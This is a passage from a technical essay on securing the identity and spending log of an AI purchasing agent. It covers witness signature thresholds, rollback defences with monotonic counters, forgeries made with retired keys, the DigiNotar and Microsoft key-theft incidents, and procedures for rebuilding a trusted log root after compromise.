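To work out how many are enough, suppose there are n witnesses, of whom at most f are dishonest, and the supplier requires t signatures. Two conflicting histories need 2t signatures between them. Since there are only n witnesses, at least 2t − n of them must have signed both. An honest witness never signs conflicting histories, so the attack is impossible if the overlap is larger than the number of dishonest witnesses:

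2t − n > f

The log also has to keep working if the dishonest witnesses refuse to sign anything. The supplier must then be able to collect t signatures from the others:

t ≤ n − f

Setting t to its largest permitted value, n − f, in the first condition gives 2(n − f) − n > f, which simplifies to n > 3f. O therefore needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses. To withstand one dishonest witness, it needs four witnesses and a threshold of three.

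| Witnesses (n) | Signatures required (t) | Witnesses who must sign both histories | Can two histories pass? | Does the log work if one witness refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | At least 1, who may be the dishonest one | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | No | No |
| 4 | 2 | Possibly none | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | At least 2, of whom one is honest | No | Yes |

Meiklejohn and colleagues show that with exactly 3f + 1 witnesses, every honest one has to be online all the time, so a group of four can't tolerate even an ordinary breakdown. If one honest witness may also be offline, O needs six witnesses and a threshold of four.

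Using witnesses adds little delay. In simulations that delayed every message by 100 milliseconds, a new root reached enough witnesses in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds under two sets of conditions. It took about 3 seconds in a harder case, where a quarter of the witnesses were dishonest and the rest could be offline 10% of the time. Readers then needed about 0.2 seconds to collect the signatures.

A supplier can also set stricter rules, such as requiring a signature from its own bank. If the supplier requires every witness to sign, one honest witness is enough to prevent a split view, but any witness can then block the log by refusing.

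The derivation treats f as a known limit, which again raises the question of whether the witnesses are independent. The 2015 paper on cosigning envisions more than 3,000 witnesses, enough to withstand about 1,000 who conspire. If one company ran 2,000 of them, the large number would offer little protection. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* makes the same point about sending updates to several logs run by one group.

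Witnesses also check only that a log has grown properly, so all four would sign a root that included the false entry from the compromised backup server. They protect only the records they watch. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the VERA system for delegation graphs does not cover deployers who sign conflicting evidence, so O should put those records in the witnessed log too.

### An old version with genuine signatures

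Unlike a split view, which requires two conflicting versions of the ledger, a rollback requires only an old one. An attacker who controls the ledger's storage could replace the current file with the one from 00:00 on day 10. The old file's signature would be valid because the ledger did sign that state. As with the accidental restore described earlier, A's later spending and O's withdrawal of its grant would disappear from the ledger.

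*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a protected program that manages a bank account containing 300. The program pays out 100 and then 200, which empties the account. The attacker then restarts the program with its first saved state, so the balance is 300 again, and has it pay out another 100.

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can rise but never fall. For O's ledger, it would work as follows:

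1. Before saving a new state, the ledger raises the counter from 41 to 42.
2. It hashes all its data, combines the hash with the number 42 and signs the result. This signed value is the seal.
3. After a restart, the ledger accepts a saved state only if the number in its seal equals the counter. It rejects the state from day 10, whose seal might contain the number 30.

*Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, points out that a badly timed crash can make such a system unusable. If the power fails after the counter reaches 42 but before the ledger saves its new state, the newest saved state is numbered 41. The ledger will reject that state and every older one at every restart.

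Memoir avoids this by keeping a short summary of all past requests in protected memory. After a crash, the program may load its previous state and repeat the last request, but an attacker cannot substitute a different request, because it wouldn't match the summary. The program must always give the same result for the same input, so that repeating the request leads to the state the program would have reached without the crash. A ledger can meet that condition but an agent ordinarily can't, so the method suits O's ledger better than A.

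Hardware counters are also slow and wear out. Matetic and colleagues found that raising the counter on Intel's processors took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that its memory failed after about 1.05 million writes. At four updates a second, the counter would last about three days. Reinstalling Intel's software or removing a battery deleted all the counters. According to *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025), most newer protected environments have no built-in counter, so they need a separate chip or counter service.

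In ROTE, a group of machines keeps the counters instead. When one machine saves a new state, it sends the new counter value to the others, and after a restart it retrieves the latest value from them. An update takes 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network. The group needs f + 2u + 1 machines if an attacker controls f of them and another u may be unreachable. To roll back the record, the attacker would have to reset the whole group to its initial state.

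Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a research blog, argues that ROTE needs 3f + 1 machines to be safe and keep working. An attacker who rolls back a machine erases its record of what it has confirmed, so the machine may confirm something incompatible to another part of the group, as a dishonest witness would. ROTE's formula gives the same number if u equals f.

None of these methods lets O deliberately restore an old state, because a counter rejects O's rollback as well as an attacker's. An operator might therefore keep a separate list of old versions that engineers may restore. Burke and colleagues show how an attacker could exploit such a list. Suppose O finds the false note in the day 11 snapshot and removes the snapshot from the list. The attacker shows an engineer the list from the day before the removal, with its genuine seal. The seal matches the list, so the engineer restores the poisoned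 snapshot.

The REBOUND system includes the history of versions and the rules for restoring them in the newest seal. A rollback then becomes a new event, so the counter rises from 42 to 43 even though the data returns to an earlier version. A separate program checks who asked for the rollback and logs the reason. In tests on software releases, REBOUND added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to complex ones. An attacker who has taken over an administrator's account could still request any rollback the rules allow, although the log would record the request.

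Readers can detect a rolled-back log by keeping the newest root they have seen. VERA does this for its revocation log with a saved checkpoint. But a new supplier has no saved root, and an attacker could keep showing an existing supplier the same root. Suppliers should therefore require recent witness signatures, for example from the past hour, and refuse A's orders if they can't get them.

### A false past signed with retired keys

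A key that A no longer uses can still sign documents. Suppose A has moved from K0 to K1 to K2, and a thief finds K1's private key in a forgotten backup. Under pre-rotation, the log entry that introduced K1 also contained the hash of K2. The thief writes a new version of that entry, replacing the hash of K2 with the hash of the thief's own key, X, and signs it with K1. The new entry is consistent with A's first entry, so the thief can then replace K1 with X.

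KERI settles such conflicts by Smith's rule that the first valid version to arrive wins. Anyone who has already stored the genuine entry will reject the thief's, but anyone who receives the thief's entry first will reject the genuine one.

Proof-of-stake blockchains have a similar problem. Participants called validators deposit money and sign new blocks of transactions, and they lose the deposit if they sign two conflicting histories. Validators can later leave and withdraw their money, after which the penalty no longer deters them. In a long-range attack, an attacker buys or steals enough of their old keys to write a different history, starting from a point when those keys controlled the chain.

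A computer that has followed the chain without interruption rejects the new version because that version conflicts with blocks the computer already treats as final. A computer that is new or has been offline for a long time starts from a trusted recent checkpoint, a block hash that its user gets from a source such as a software developer or another user. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, named this reliance on outside information "weak subjectivity" in 2014.

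KERI relies on what witnesses and readers have stored about each agent, while a single blockchain checkpoint covers every account. The checkpoint makes joining simple, but whoever supplies it could direct many newcomers to the same false history. KERI spreads that risk over more parties, though it needs reliable witnesses for every agent.

A newcomer needs outside help under either system. Suppose a new supplier receives both versions of A's key history on day 20. Both begin with the same entry, every signature is valid, and the signers chose the dates themselves, so the supplier can't tell from the signatures which version existed first. It needs a timestamp from an outside authority, a witness's stored copy, or a recent root from someone it already trusts. For example, O could print the current root in each new supplier's contract.

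Destroying retired private keys would prevent most of these attacks, but nobody can prove to an outsider that no copy exists. The same applies to the witnesses' old keys, since a thief with enough of them could forge witness signatures on the false history.

### Taking over the authority that admits identities

All the numbers above depend on a list of who counts as a witness. An attacker who takes over the authority that maintains the list can add three false witnesses to O's four. If the threshold stays at three, the false witnesses can approve any history. The attacker could also register another agent under A's name or have a false reviewer admitted as independent.

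This happened to DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites and government services. According to Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of an official investigation, an intruder entered the company's outer network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew of and believed it had contained the attack.

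It had missed a certificate that covered Google's websites. Attackers used it for weeks to intercept traffic from about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, until somebody published the certificate on 28 August. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises DigiNotar, which went bankrupt after the attack, for not reporting it immediately to customers or the authorities.

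Investigators found that the intruder had controlled all eight DigiNotar servers that issued certificates. DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware module, but the compromised servers could use any key that staff had activated. The intruder had also tampered with the logs, most of which were on the same servers. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but warned that a lack of suspicious log entries did not prove that nothing else had happened.

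The intruder might also have issued certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Nobody could then tell which certificates to keep, so the rules for certificate issuers required DigiNotar to revoke them all and required software makers to remove the company from their lists of trusted issuers. An independent, witnessed log of every certificate might have saved the genuine ones from revocation.

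### Microsoft's stolen signing key

An attacker who has an authority's signing key can forge credentials without using the authority's servers. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, describes how a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to make its own access tokens. The tokens gave the group access to e-mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The group downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the US State Department alone.

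Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced keys of this type by hand until 2021, when the company stopped because the process had contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic warning for old keys. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government accounts as well.

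The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023 and told Microsoft the next day. The department could see the access only because it paid for a more expensive licence with additional logs. On 26 June, Microsoft discovered that the attackers' tokens were signed with the 2016 key but had not come from its own identity system. The company disabled the key in late June and cleared stored data so that other systems would stop accepting the forged tokens.

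Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how the key was stolen. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a system crash, but it had found no such file and didn't correct the announcement until March 2024. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the attackers had obtained the key, partly because it lacked the necessary logs. The Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have detected or stopped the attack itself by checking for tokens that were not made by its own method.

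O could apply the same idea by having the authorization server log every token it issues and the bank refuse any token without an entry. As with the log of A's signatures described earlier, this works only if the thief cannot also write to the log. O would still need a planned retirement date for each key and an alarm if the key was not retired by then.

### Rebuilding the record from several copies

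After such an attack, O may have several copies of the log and no reason to fully trust any of them. The table shows an example in which four parties have kept signed roots, with letters standing for the roots' values.

| Holder | Root for 6 entries | Root for 7 entries | Root for 8 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | R | S | T |
| The bank | R | S | None saved |
| An outside witness | R | V | W |
| The log's operator | R | V | W |

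All four agree on the first six entries, since a root depends on every entry before it. They disagree from entry 7 onward, so the dispute concerns the hash of A's snapshot from day 11 and the revocation of K0. O can rebuild the record as follows:

1. **Stop the old log.** Nobody adds entries to it, and services suspend payments and key changes that depend on it.
2. **Gather the copies.** O obtains each one directly from its holder and finds out where the holder got it. Two copies from the same server count as one.
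3. **Find the last point of agreement.** O compares roots halfway through the log, then halves the remaining range each time. Even a log with a million entries needs only about 20 comparisons between two holders, provided that they can supply the roots for those points.
4. **Recover the entries.** A root can verify entries but can't recreate them, so somebody must have the full text. O recomputes the root from that copy and checks that the result is R.
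5. **Look for false entries in the agreed part.** All four holders may have copied an entry that was false from the start, so O also compares snapshots and grants with outside evidence. If entry 6 is false, O has to go back further.
6. **Start a new root.** The first entry of the new log contains R and names the copies that O compared and the people who approved the decision. The operator and witnesses use new keys, which they give to suppliers in person or through another channel that doesn't depend on the old keys.
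7. **Mark the later entries as unproven.** O keeps them available and adds them to the new log one at a time, as bank records, timestamps or the parties concerned confirm them.

If step 3 required every holder to agree, one dishonest holder could move the point of agreement back to the beginning by supplying a false copy. With four independent holders, at most one of them dishonest, O can instead require three matching roots. As with witnesses, two conflicting roots could each have three supporters only if an honest holder had endorsed both.

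O should refuse an unproven grant or new key, but keep an unproven revocation in force until someone shows it to be false. Entry 8 would therefore continue to block K0. Zhu and Wang similarly keep all earlier revocations when a population restarts from a fresh root. O should also use the highest credible figure for spending. If the agreed ledger shows 35 units and the bank's records show 60, A's successor gets at most 40.

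Because of this caution, an attacker who wrote a false revocation could keep an honest agent from working until O had investigated the revocation. For a purchasing agent, that seems better than letting a thief spend money under a disputed grant.

### Who may declare a new root

The parties should agree in advance on a group with separate interests, such as O, the bank and an outside auditor, and require at least two of its members to approve this decision. The log's operator should not decide alone, because it may be the attacker or may want to hide a mistake, and nor should A's deployer, because it could choose a point before an embarrassing entry. D's company should decide which of its own delegations to confirm.

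After the DigiNotar attack, several organisations each controlled part of the response. The company's board and the Dutch state appointed a director to act on the state's behalf, while makers of browsers and other software decided whether their products would still trust DigiNotar's certificates.

The power to declare a new root is itself a target. Anyone who controls it can remove a revocation, admit new keys or choose a version of the history that suits them, which is everything the five attacks are meant to achieve. An attacker could also damage the log to trigger an emergency procedure with weaker checks than the normal one.

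Limits on the group's power reduce this risk. O could let any member suspend the record immediately but require two members and a waiting period to restart it. The group could choose only a point that enough separate copies support, and it would have to publish the old log and its reasons. A malicious member could still halt purchasing repeatedly, so the others need a way to replace that member. Whoever can replace members becomes another target.

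Suppliers can also refuse to accept the new root. In 2016, most Ethereum users adopted a change to the blockchain that reversed a large theft. Those who objected kept using the unchanged version, which became Ethereum Classic. If O's suppliers split in the same way, only some would recognise A's new generation, and O would have to settle the dispute by contract or in court.
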